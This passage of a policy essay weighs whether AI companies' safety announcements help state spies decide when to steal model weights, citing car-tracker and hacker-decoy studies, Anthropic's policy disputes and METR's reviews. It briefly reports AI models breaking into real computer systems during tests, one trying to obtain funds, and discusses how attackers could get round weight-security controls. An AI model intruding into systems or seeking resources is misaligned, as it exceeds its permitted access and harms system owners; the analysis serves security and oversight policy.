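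A second difference is that the attacker in Bier and colleagues' model observes the protection itself, which Bier thought reasonable for things like expensive building work. Outsiders can't see whether two people must approve each request for access to the weights, or how fast data can leave a server. They see only what the company says about these controls.

An AI company can guard its best model more closely without telling anyone, so unlike a defender whose spending is visible, it doesn't have to leave the model less secure to keep its value secret. But its claims about security deter less than visible defences would, because a company with poor security could make the same claims. A state that read the *Financial Times* report putting OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's SL3 would have reason to discount those companies' claims.

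Bier and colleagues also assumed that a defender can buy protection in small amounts, each adding less than the one before. Bier's example of protection that comes only in large units is the air marshal, an armed guard who travels on a passenger plane. A government that can't afford one for every flight does better by hiding which flights have them. Moving a model onto a completely isolated network is similarly hard to do partially. If a company could afford this for only one model, it would have a reason not to say which. The comparison is imperfect because nobody needs to know which flight carries a marshal, whereas regulators and critics may want to know which model has the stronger protection.

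Publicity may also change how well a target is protected, an effect the simpler models leave out. In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, Shapiro and Siegel (2010) argued that revealing a target's known weaknesses can do more good than harm if the target would otherwise stay poorly defended. They cited US Government Accountability Office reports on weak defences at commercial nuclear power plants, which helped overcome the industry's resistance to stricter standards. If public scrutiny led an AI company to improve its security sooner, the improvement could outweigh what attackers learned.

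### Hidden and publicly known car trackers

Car theft offers an unusually good test of visible and hidden protection, because the same device has been sold both ways. Lojack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. When the owner reports a theft, the company switches it on remotely and helps the police find the car. The device does not stop a thief from driving away, but about 90% of stolen cars that have it are found within 24 hours of the report.

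In the United States, thieves could not tell which cars had Lojack, a hidden tracker. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, used this to measure how much one owner's precaution protects other owners. A hidden tracker does not make its own car less likely to be stolen than the car beside it, so any fall in the overall theft rate benefits all owners. Lojack reached Massachusetts in 1986 and was in 12 markets by the end of 1994, which allowed comparisons between markets as it spread.

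NBER's research summary, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, reports that after Lojack arrived, car theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark, and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach. Other changes in those cities may have contributed. Ayres and Levitt estimated that every three devices prevented about one theft a year, and they found no appreciable change in other crimes.

To be deterred, thieves had to know that some cars carried hidden trackers. The public knew this but didn't know which cars had them. An AI company would do something similar if it announced stronger security without naming the model it protects.

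In Mexico, by contrast, Ford dealers advertised which models had Lojack. Ford had agreed to fit it to selected new models in four states, starting with the Windstar minivan in one state in 2001. In *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, Gonzalez-Navarro (2013) used insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004 to study how thefts of those models and of other cars changed.

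Gonzalez-Navarro compared each group of cars with its own past, allowing for the cars' age and number and for trends in each state. The usual comparison, between states with trackers and states without, would exaggerate the benefit if thieves moved to the states without trackers, because thefts would rise in the states used as a benchmark.

| Cars | Thefts a year before trackers | Estimated change |
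|---|---|---|
| Tracked Ford models, in states with trackers | 247 | Down 119 (48%) |
| The same models, in other states | 42 | Up 22 (52%) |
| Other models, in states with trackers | 3,873 | Down 298, not statistically significant |
| Other models, in other states | 824 | Up 42, not statistically significant |

The trackers prevented many thefts, but about 18% of the reduction reappeared as thefts of the same Ford models in states without trackers. The increase was concentrated in states within 320 kilometres of the programme, where the theft risk for those models rose by 156%. Thieves probably went to other states because they were supplying a market for parts, and a garage that needs a door for a Windstar can't use one from another model.

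The evidence that thieves did not switch to other models is weaker. The margin of error for other models in the tracker states is about 460 thefts a year in either direction, so a shift of 119 thefts to them could have gone unnoticed. But Gonzalez-Navarro looked separately at the types of car for which a tracked Ford was available, such as minivans and saloons, and found no sign of an increase.

Protection also continued to deter theft when it became less certain. Ford paid for the first year of the tracking service, and only 60% of owners renewed it after that. Thieves could not see who had renewed. Theft risk was 51% lower in the first year and 44% lower in the second, a small difference given how many cars were no longer protected. Gonzalez-Navarro noted that thieves may not have known that owners could let the service lapse.

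Visible alarms also seem to divert burglars to homes without them. *Alarming Behavior*, a dissertation on burglar alarms, estimated the size of this effect but concluded that alarms probably do more good than harm overall.

The car studies are good evidence that publicity about protection can deter thieves, and that some thieves go elsewhere. They provide almost no evidence about whether protection attracts thieves by revealing value. A car thief already knows what a Windstar is worth, and Ford fitted the trackers to sell more cars, not because it had private information about their value. Someone choosing among unreleased AI models would learn much more from a company's decision to protect one of them.

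Trackers also make a thief likely to lose a stolen car within a day. A company that discovers a theft of model weights can't take the copy back, so it has to deter thieves by making theft less likely to succeed or its consequences worse.

### Telling hackers about decoys

An experiment with professional hackers comes closer to the situation of an intruder inside an AI company. *The Tularosa Study*, by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, tested how decoys affect attackers and whether it matters if the attackers know about them. The participants were red teamers, people whose job is to attack computer systems to test them.

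Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed the results for 123 participants. Each spent a day attacking a copy of the same simulated network, which had 50 real machines. For half the groups, the researchers added 50 decoys that looked real when scanned but could not be broken into. They also told some participants, both with and without decoys on their network, "There may be deception on the network."

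| Group | People | Successful break-ins reported, average | Attempts detected on real machines with one common exploit, average | Valuable files taken, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 | 180 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 | 63 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 | 60 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 | 31 |

Decoys clearly hindered the hackers. On average, those who faced them reported fewer successful break-ins and sent less data to real machines. The totals for stolen files are less reliable because only 19 people took any. Everyone who faced decoys triggered a decoy's alarm before reporting a successful break-in to a real machine.

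A warning on its own had no statistically significant effect, though the group that received a warning but faced no decoys reported fewer break-ins than the group that had neither. Some people in the first group blamed traps that did not exist, and one of them described spending most of the day "going down rabbit holes that led me nowhere". Ferguson-Walter and colleagues thought that a warning might work better on a real network, where more things go wrong and an attacker could mistake ordinary faults for traps.

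Among people who did face decoys, those who received the warning aimed one popular attack tool at an average of 3.4 decoys, compared with 1.7 for those who did not. They also set off their first alarm after about 12 minutes instead of 21. Apparently many of them went looking for the deception, and one wrote, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception". Telling attackers about the defence drew their attention to it, which in this case helped the defender.

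Only 11 people in the warned group tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 in the unwarned group. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues took this as a sign that the warned hackers had made less progress, but the warning could also have helped some of them avoid decoys. The warned hackers also did poorly against the real machines, which supports the researchers' interpretation. Only one participant correctly identified any decoy, and that person also mistook several real machines for fakes.

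The experiment suggests that an AI company can mention its decoys in general terms, as Anthropic did when it disclosed that it used honeypots, without making them useless. But the warning in the experiment was vague, and the researchers expected that revealing where the decoys were and how they worked would make them less effective. A state would also have more time to tell real machines from fakes. More than half the participants said their usual assignments lasted a week or longer, and an intelligence service might spend months inside a network.

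The experiment can't show whether publicity deters attackers from trying. The researchers hired the participants to attack that network on that day, so the participants could not choose an easier network, wait a year or decide that the attempt was not worth the risk. They also faced no punishment if caught.

### Thieves who can switch and states that can wait

Bier and colleagues' model shows how much better protection must be to make an attacker change targets. Suppose two targets are worth v₁ and v₂ to the attacker, and attacks on them succeed with probabilities s₁ and s₂. The attacker switches from the first target to the second when v₁ × s₁ is less than v₂ × s₂, which means that

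s₁ ÷ s₂ < v₂ ÷ v₁

If the second-best car is worth 10% less than the best, a thief will switch to it once stealing the best car is more than 10% less likely to succeed than stealing the other. If one AI model is worth ten times as much as any other, an attacker will switch only when stealing it is less than a tenth as likely to succeed as stealing another. A modest improvement in security can therefore divert an ordinary thief but may do little to divert a state that wants the decisive generation of models.

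Even a government that wants one particular model may be able to choose where to steal it. The car thieves looked for the same Ford in another Mexican state, and a spy could look for the same weights on another company's systems. If a developer strengthens its own offices and data centres but cloud companies also run its models, attackers may target the cloud companies instead. A government that merely wants a leading model could turn to a rival developer whose best model is nearly as good. How well an announcement deters theft therefore depends partly on the security of other companies.

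A state can also gain more by waiting than a thief who needs car parts this month, because a state that keeps its access may find a much better model in a year. Better protection can encourage it to wait while it looks for a way around the new controls. For example, if two people must approve every request for the weights, an intelligence service that has recruited one employee might try to recruit another.

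The delay gives the company time to close the route and improve its security, and the current model may be out of date before the state is ready to steal it. But if the state finds another way in, it may steal a more valuable model than it would have taken at first. A low count of attempted thefts in the months after an announcement could look reassuring even if the announcement had only postponed an attack.

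In Bier's analysis, extra protection adds little when attackers would already have to give up a lot to attack, because they will probably stay away anyway. A state that is saving its access for a much better model may therefore need little discouragement, unless it concludes from an announcement that the better model has arrived.

Controls like those of ASL-3 should greatly reduce criminals' chance of stealing a model, and most criminals have easier ways to make money, so publicity about the controls gives them a good reason to go elsewhere. The same controls hinder a determined state much less, so one announcement could deter a criminal group but encourage a state to steal the model.

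## What public announcements achieve

A company that stopped announcing safety levels would deny state attackers some information, but it would also lose whatever the announcements achieve. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it said it had hoped the original would push its own staff to build safeguards in time, set an example for other companies and lawmakers, and help the world agree on how dangerous AI was becoming. Outsiders also value announcements because they can use them to check whether a company keeps its word.

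A state deciding when to steal wants to know which model crossed a threshold and when. If a benefit of an announcement depends on the public knowing this too, the company can get that benefit only by accepting the extra expected harm from theft that results from attackers learning it. If the public needs to know only the rules, or a trusted inspector could hold the details, the company might get the benefit more safely.

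### The dispute over cloud providers

Under ASL-3, Anthropic promised strong protection against corporate spies, among other attackers. In November 2025 a critic argued that the company was breaking this promise, because Claude's weights also run on other companies' computers.

The critic complained that Anthropic had promised more than it could deliver. Amazon and Google already hosted Claude in many ordinary data centres, and Microsoft had just agreed to do so. A senior executive at one of these companies could give a team of spies physical access to the machines, and the critic thought a competent team could then extract the weights. The critic did not expect this to happen, and estimated a chance of about 6% that any of the three companies would think it worth the risk within a year.

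Anthropic's deputy head of information security replied that ASL-3 applied everywhere the models ran, with no exception for cloud companies, but declined to discuss particular partners. He and a colleague who worked on the policy also pointed to the 14 May 2025 change, which excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers in scope, and they read "insiders" to include some people at the cloud companies. The critic objected that readers took the word to mean Anthropic's own employees, and that the broader reading might exempt 2,000 to 3,000 people rather than the 50 to 100 they had expected.

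The colleague then narrowed the exemption to people with authorized access to the weights, and doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had such access. The exemption therefore didn't cover cloud staff who could access the machines but weren't authorized to access the weights, and the colleague had the impression that Anthropic was well protected against them.

Another participant in the discussion pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that no operator can read a customer's data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in the design. The critic answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have often found a way in. Anthropic had also published a paper on what data centres would need to resist such attacks, and the critic took this as a sign that they still lacked those protections. Outsiders could not settle the disagreement without knowing Anthropic's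 arrangements with its partners.

The two sides never agreed, but the critic had found a real ambiguity. The colleague offered to press for clearer wording in the next policy, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) no longer lists the attackers that ASL-3 must stop. Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite and was giving his own views, acknowledged that Anthropic's staff had been confused too. Some thought ASL-3 should stop even technical employees with authorized access to the weights, while others thought the company was aiming lower.

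### Security for models that speed up AI research

Other critics could accept ASL-3 security for models that help with weapons but thought it too weak for models that help with AI research. Anthropic's 2025 policy required only ASL-3 security for a model that could do a junior researcher's work, because the company worried more that such a model would commit sabotage than that it would be stolen. The critics wanted ASL-4 security because a thief could use the model to speed up its own research.

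One critic conceded that much stronger security would slow research. Whenever a researcher did anything unusual with the weights, someone else might have to inspect the code, and offices and data centres might have no internet connection.

Anthropic moved further from what these critics wanted. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2026 rewrite dropped the junior-researcher threshold and the promise of stronger security above it. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state programmes within about two years without pausing development or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

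Both disputes were about which attackers a standard should cover. The critics could have made the same arguments if Anthropic had published the standard and said that it applied to some of its models, without disclosing that Opus 4 was under ASL-3 and Sonnet 4 was not.

Checking whether a company met a deadline requires knowing the model and the date. The post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that Anthropic was late under its own 30-day rule for internal models. It adds that Anthropic may have had to publish sooner, when it gave Claude Mythos to a small group of outside customers, because this could count as a public release. Anthropic published its risk analysis on 7 April, the day it announced the model. The writer could make this case afterwards, when Mythos was no longer secret.

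An inspector with private access can check things that the public can't. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, used non-public material from Anthropic to assess the company's February 2026 argument that the risk from automated research was very low. METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim, and readers learned this without Anthropic having to publish all the evidence. A similar inspector might also have been able to settle the cloud dispute.

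### Pressure inside the company

Anthropic calls its policy a "forcing function". Once the company has said that a dangerous model needs certain safeguards before launch, its staff have a deadline for building them. Anthropic says this pressure led to its filters against weapons-related requests, which it improved to meet the ASL-3 standard.

According to Karnofsky, a public promise helped because protecting a model against jailbreaks took work from many departments. Engineers had to build the filters into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and the companies hosting Claude had to run the same filters. Many of these people were busy and had their own opinions about what was dangerous. Because leaders had publicly committed to the goal, anyone who got in its way could expect an argument. Karnofsky thinks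 the prospect of embarrassment was enough, whether or not anyone believed the company would really stop training models.

Writing for the public also helped. When Karnofsky worked on the report about the ASL-3 safeguards, gathering the information in one place showed Anthropic where it was weakest. Since then, when someone has proposed loosening a filter, colleagues have often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update.

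The results were less clear for weight security. Anthropic put much effort into limiting how fast data can leave its systems. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many duller improvements that would have protected it more generally. He is well placed to know, though he also helped design the policy. His account can't show what Anthropic would have done without a public promise.

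The pressure can also discourage a company from admitting that a model is dangerous. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have obliged Anthropic to slow or pause development. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

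Such pressure would make the remaining announcements more useful to a thief. Suppose the company in the worked example becomes so reluctant that its probabilities of announcing fall from 0.9 and 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.1. The likelihood ratio rises from 3 to 7. A state that started with an estimate of 0.20 raises it to 0.64 and attacks, whereas before it would have kept waiting. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that a threshold with severe consequences for the company can also be the most informative to a spy. Anthropic removed some of the consequences in 2026, which may have made its future declarations more honest but less revealing.

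A forcing function depends on a promise made in advance, so the company doesn't have to name a model publicly. For example, Anthropic's new *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets public goals such as starting ambitious security research and keeping central records of all critical AI development. Readers can ask whether Anthropic has met these goals without knowing how good its latest model is.

But someone has to notice if the company ignores a threshold that a model has crossed, and employees can do this if they see the evidence. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy was to share complete Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees, because some of the information is too sensitive to spread more widely. Each additional reader could object to a bad decision, but could also be someone a foreign intelligence service has recruited.

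### A corrected risk rating

In February 2026, Anthropic's first Risk Report rated the risk of its models contributing to a biological or chemical catastrophe as very low. In August, the company retroactively raised that rating to low after finding that its filters against biological misuse had not been running on contractors' traffic for eleven months.

The gap lasted so long, according to The Next Web, because contractors' requests carried a marker meant for internal use, which turned off both the filters and the records that would have alerted reviewers. The contractors exchanged about 133 million messages with the models in this way. Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the messages for harmful biological content, and it flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises that deliberately tested the safeguards. Staff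 read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The original rating was therefore wrong mainly because Anthropic had overlooked a possible route to misuse. Nobody is known to have used that route. The company admitted that it was now more likely to have other gaps it didn't know about. Mowshowitz's opinion of Anthropic improved slightly, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad but hadn't expected the company to reveal them all.

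Anthropic's policy helps explain why the correction became public, because it requires each Risk Report to discuss important differences between the safeguards the company described last time and those it actually had. Because the February rating was public, readers could see that it had changed. This doesn't show that publishing helped Anthropic find the gap, which ended in April, four months before the August report.

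The correction was about a group of users and a failed filter. In the same document, Anthropic also said which model was its best and disclosed that Model 2 existed. It could have explained the mistake without disclosing either.

Anthropic says it discloses such failures partly so that other developers will check for the same problem. A private warning could have done that too, but the public would have gone on believing the February rating unless Anthropic had corrected it separately.

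### Examples for companies and evidence for lawmakers

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one in 2023. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so. Anthropic also thinks its example influenced laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice, which require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks.

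Karnofsky argues that lawmakers find it much easier to require something that companies already do. Officials care a great deal about whether a safety measure would slow the industry, and a company that has adopted the measure can show them that it is practical. But he doesn't think any government has come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause.

Companies can also copy bad examples. Williams and Freund worry that developers will use Anthropic's 2026 changes as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adopting its Risk Reports.

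For this purpose, other companies and lawmakers mostly need to see the policies and know that the safeguards work at a reasonable cost. They don't need to know what day a particular model crossed a threshold.

Anthropic had also hoped that when a model crossed an important threshold, the company could use the evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act. This is the benefit that most clearly requires people outside the company to know which model crossed and when, but Anthropic says it largely did not happen. The tests were too ambiguous, and a company unsure whether its own model was dangerous could not make a strong case to anyone else. More than nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, and despite a large controlled trial, Karnofsky still saw no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic also blames a political climate that favours growth and competition.

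A definite announcement might persuade governments more easily than a tentative one, but it also gives spies better evidence about the model. OpenAI confirmed that Astra had Critical cyber abilities, whereas Anthropic said only that it could not rule out the danger from Opus 4.

Legislators can also use a disclosure to ask for more information. After Anthropic revealed that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests, Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, sent it questions. In a second letter, his office complained that the company had not fully answered. It asked which models and tests were among the 141,006 runs Anthropic had reviewed, whether the company could confirm that there were only three incidents, and how one model had tried to obtain funds. Anthropic could answer such questions privately, but Casar had to know about the incidents before he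 could ask.

### Agreed limits on capability

In late 2026 some company leaders proposed limits that would apply to every developer. Attendees at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, had already debated the idea over a weekend by early October, according to *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026). Newton attributed some of the debate's urgency to the OpenAI model that had breached Hugging Face's systems.

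On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the leading companies agree on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Companies would need adequate safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as people gained confidence in the systems' safety and security (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Altman and Brockman argued that people might be unable to control an AI far beyond their understanding, even if it had exactly the goals its makers intended.

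Companies can't keep to a shared limit without a shared measure. Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026) reports that a week earlier Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity as the measure. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) makes clear that perplexity might be only part of the test.

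Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better prediction. Before each word, the model gives every possible next word a probability. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next. If a model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words.

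On 4 December Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate. He argued that perplexity is easy to manipulate and misses much of what makes a model capable. He also thought that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error.

If companies routinely published a number like this for each new model, a foreign intelligence service could use it to compare models across companies and generations. But Kaplan's objections would apply to that comparison too. If two models can have the same perplexity and very different abilities, the number is a poor guide to which one to steal.

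While every company was at an agreed limit, a state would also have less reason to save its access for a better model. An agreement to raise the limit would then alert every intelligence service that a new generation was coming. Theft would become less likely to succeed if companies had to show, before the limit was raised, that they could keep the weights from states, but not if they only had to show that the model behaved well.

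Anthropic has made promises that depend on what its rivals do. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model past Anthropic's automated-research threshold, it will delay its own such model until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will at least match their safeguards or delay. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions apply. To judge them, Anthropic would need to know about its rivals' best unreleased models, which are the ones a spy would most like to know about.

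The companies can cooperate without making this information public. An inspector they all trusted could collect the figures and report only whether everyone was within the limit. Secrecy would be harder if the companies insisted on seeing one another's figures, especially if one company might pass them to a government that wanted to steal a model.

A government might also have to join the agreement. Under Anthropic's policy, developers need not treat those bound by a credible safety regime as threats to one another's weights. Its joining would reduce the risk of disclosure by removing a potential thief, but only if it could be trusted to keep the agreement.

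### Announcements as marketing

A company that announces its model is dangerous also tells customers that the model is powerful. Sceptics suspect this is part of the purpose. *techyes*, for example, accused Anthropic of hyping Claude Mythos. Companies may also profit from looking responsible. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust* asks how much Anthropic benefited from people relying on promises it later abandoned.

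Williams and Freund think Anthropic let people believe its promise to pause was firmer than it was, and Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for that impression. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that outsiders saw the safety levels as a way to bind Anthropic to its promises, or at least to make it admit when it had not kept them. Anthropic did publish its change of policy, so the levels achieved the second of these aims.

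The August Risk Report also contains some self-promotion. It lists the benefits of having Anthropic at the forefront of AI and concludes that they justify the company's continued AI development. Mowshowitz saw some merit in the list but noted that Anthropic could hardly be objective about it. Marketing doesn't explain the rest of the report well, because a company that only wanted to impress customers would not have disclosed eleven months without filters.

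If announcements are partly advertising, a state should give them less weight. A company that gains from calling its models dangerous will call more of its ordinary models dangerous, which makes an announcement weaker evidence that the model is dangerous. Lawmakers have the same reason to discount the announcements.

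## Publishing less, publishing later and reporting in confidence

A company can let outsiders check its safety work without publishing everything immediately. It can redact parts of a public report and let an inspector read them, delay publication until the information is less useful to a thief, or report only to officials. But these methods also withhold information from people who might have caught a mistake.

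### Redaction in Anthropic's policy

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic may redact the public version of a Risk Report to meet legal duties, protect trade secrets or people's privacy, or withhold information that someone could use to cause harm. It must acknowledge each redaction and tries to give a brief reason, though it warns that the reason will often be very general. At least 200 employees receive the complete report, and other staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions.

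Anthropic must bring in an outside reviewer when a Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and is so heavily redacted that someone reading only the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (which is meant to hold Anthropic to its mission) can each decide that the redactions are that heavy. Employees who have read the full report can object if they think the public version hides too much. The Trust can also ask for a review of any Risk Report.

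A reviewer must know how tests of AI models can mislead, have no financial interest in Anthropic, and have reasons to be candid. Anthropic sends the reviewer the report within a week of giving it to the board, removes only what it legally must, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer judges both the report's argument and its redactions. For the redactions, the reviewer considers whether the stated reasons are good, whether Anthropic has balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether any redacted passage matters to a disagreement between the reviewer and Anthropic. The reviewer may not publish confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size.

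If Anthropic sought reviews only when the rule required them, news of a review would reveal that a model had crossed the threshold a state cares about most. Anthropic has avoided this so far by also seeking reviews when it had not declared any such crossing. As long as it keeps doing so, a spy can't infer from a review that a model has crossed the threshold.

### What METR could see and publish

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report shows what a reviewer can learn through private access. Anthropic argued that automated research posed very little risk, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6, and METR found this case inadequately supported. On 6 March the company gave METR an unpublished document containing the survey questions, an internal critique of the report, and some results from its monitoring for faster AI progress. METR also drew on an earlier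 review, for which it had read five passages missing from the public version of another report and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

The survey was weaker than it appeared to outsiders. Employees had to estimate whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was a probability below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. Five participants first gave higher answers. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

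Nobody could have found that error by reading the public report. METR could explain it without revealing anything useful to a thief, since Opus 4.6 had been on sale for months.

That long public record also made METR's job easier. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because it had tested the model itself and had seen no credible reports of customers using it to automate a field of research. A reviewer of an unreleased model like Model 2 has no customer reports to draw on and depends much more on what the company provides. The public also knows less about such a model, so it has to trust the reviewer more, even though the reviewer has less evidence.

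Anthropic could redact or veto METR's review but did neither. METR could have disclosed any redactions, and it hoped to remove the veto in future. But the veto still applied in October, when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review relatively lightweight and said they based it only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic again made no redactions, and its feedback led to minor changes.

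On 15 October, Anthropic went further and announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The company explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing and training, was commercially sensitive. It would let evaluators see this material and publish their conclusions.

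The first results, on 5 November, were far more heavily redacted. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A state trying to catch up in AI is also an AI developer, so redactions aimed at commercial rivals should hinder it too.

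However, these measures hide methods better than they hide value. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but calls it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic had written publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while its central estimate in the private version was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

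For the public, this outside review worked well, because it corrected wording that was true but left readers with too firm an impression. A foreign intelligence service could also read the correction. The August report had given a state waiting for automated research a reason to keep waiting, and METR's review weakened that reason. Anthropic had kept the evidence confidential, but the verdict is more useful than the evidence to a state deciding when to use its access.

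METR did at least publish the verdict late, 113 days after 15 July. Four days later, Anthropic released new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, so a thief acting on the review would have had to consider whether the models it discussed were still the ones to steal.

A foreign intelligence service could recruit or hack any reviewer with deep access, just as it could any of the 200 employees who see full reports. A handful of vetted evaluators adds little to that number, but they work for a small non-profit, which may find it harder than Anthropic to protect its laptops and staff from a state.

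### Describing security work after finishing it

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, which took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic gave three reasons when it described the effort on 31 August. Mythos was capable enough to be "a target for well-resourced attackers". The company was using so many autonomous agents that its usual ways of controlling and monitoring access no longer suited them. It was also adding computing infrastructure faster than a fixed security effort could cover.

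About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers left model training to help, and the product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before going back to its old job, and most had done so by early summer.

The company reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold model weights. It blocked all outbound traffic from its computing clusters except what it had specifically allowed, and required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating. It also retired old systems and became better at noticing odd behaviour on its machines.

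For nearly five months, an attacker reading Anthropic's publications would have known that Mythos was exceptional but not that the company was rebuilding the defences around it. This helped the company, because an attacker who hears that a way in will soon close has a reason to use it at once.

In Axelrod and Iliev's die-roll example, the attacker waits for a roll of at least 3. Suppose news of a security drive makes the attacker halve its estimates of persistence and stealth, to 0.4 and 0.2. If the attacker then strikes every year for as long as the access lasts, the access is worth 3.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9 × 0.2), or about 4.27. By striking now, the attacker gives up 0.9 × (0.4 − 0.2) × 4.27 in future gains, or about 0.77. The lowest roll is worth 1, so the attacker should strike on any roll. Announcing security work before it is done could therefore bring on the theft that the work is meant to prevent.

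OpenAI took that risk in August 2026. Its security work was still under way when it announced that Astra might have reached the Critical level. It had a reason to announce this early, because outsiders could then see that it had halted some of its work on the model. Anthropic's order of events was safer for the defences, though it had announced Mythos itself on 7 April, just as the work began.

Anthropic described the work in a post about its models breaking into real computer systems, and might have described it later, or never, without those incidents. It did not claim to have kept quiet for security reasons. An attacker already inside its network could also have seen old systems disappear and outbound connections fail without reading any announcement.

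In the meantime, nobody outside could judge whether a company with a model like Mythos was protecting it well enough. Anthropic had concluded in April that "our exposure was growing faster than our defenses". Lawmakers and the customers trying the model would have wanted to know that at the time, but they learned it after most of the work was done. A company that chooses when to disclose can also wait until it has a solution for every problem it admits.

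Security researchers have dealt with a similar conflict for years. When Google's Project Zero team finds a flaw in software, it tells the maker privately and normally publishes the details after 90 days, whether or not the maker has fixed it. This gives the maker time to work on a fix without letting it delay publication indefinitely. An AI company could likewise promise to describe major changes in its security within, say, six months of starting them.

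The company could also prove that it had not altered a dated internal report before releasing it, by publishing a cryptographic hash of the report at once and the report itself months later. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document, and in practice nobody can find a different document that gives the same string, so readers could check that the report matched the hash. The company would have to publish hashes on a fixed schedule, whatever the reports contained, because a hash that appeared only after important events would reveal that one had happened.

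### What the laws require companies to publish

Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have each directed some safety information to the public and some to officials. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, and the Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but AI companies can use it to show they comply with the AI Act.

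| | Companies publish | They may leave out | Only officials receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A safety framework; summaries of risk assessments when a model launches | Trade secrets, and details that bear on cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months; incident reports within 15 days |
| RAISE Act | Much the same | Much the same | Much the same, but incident reports within 72 hours |
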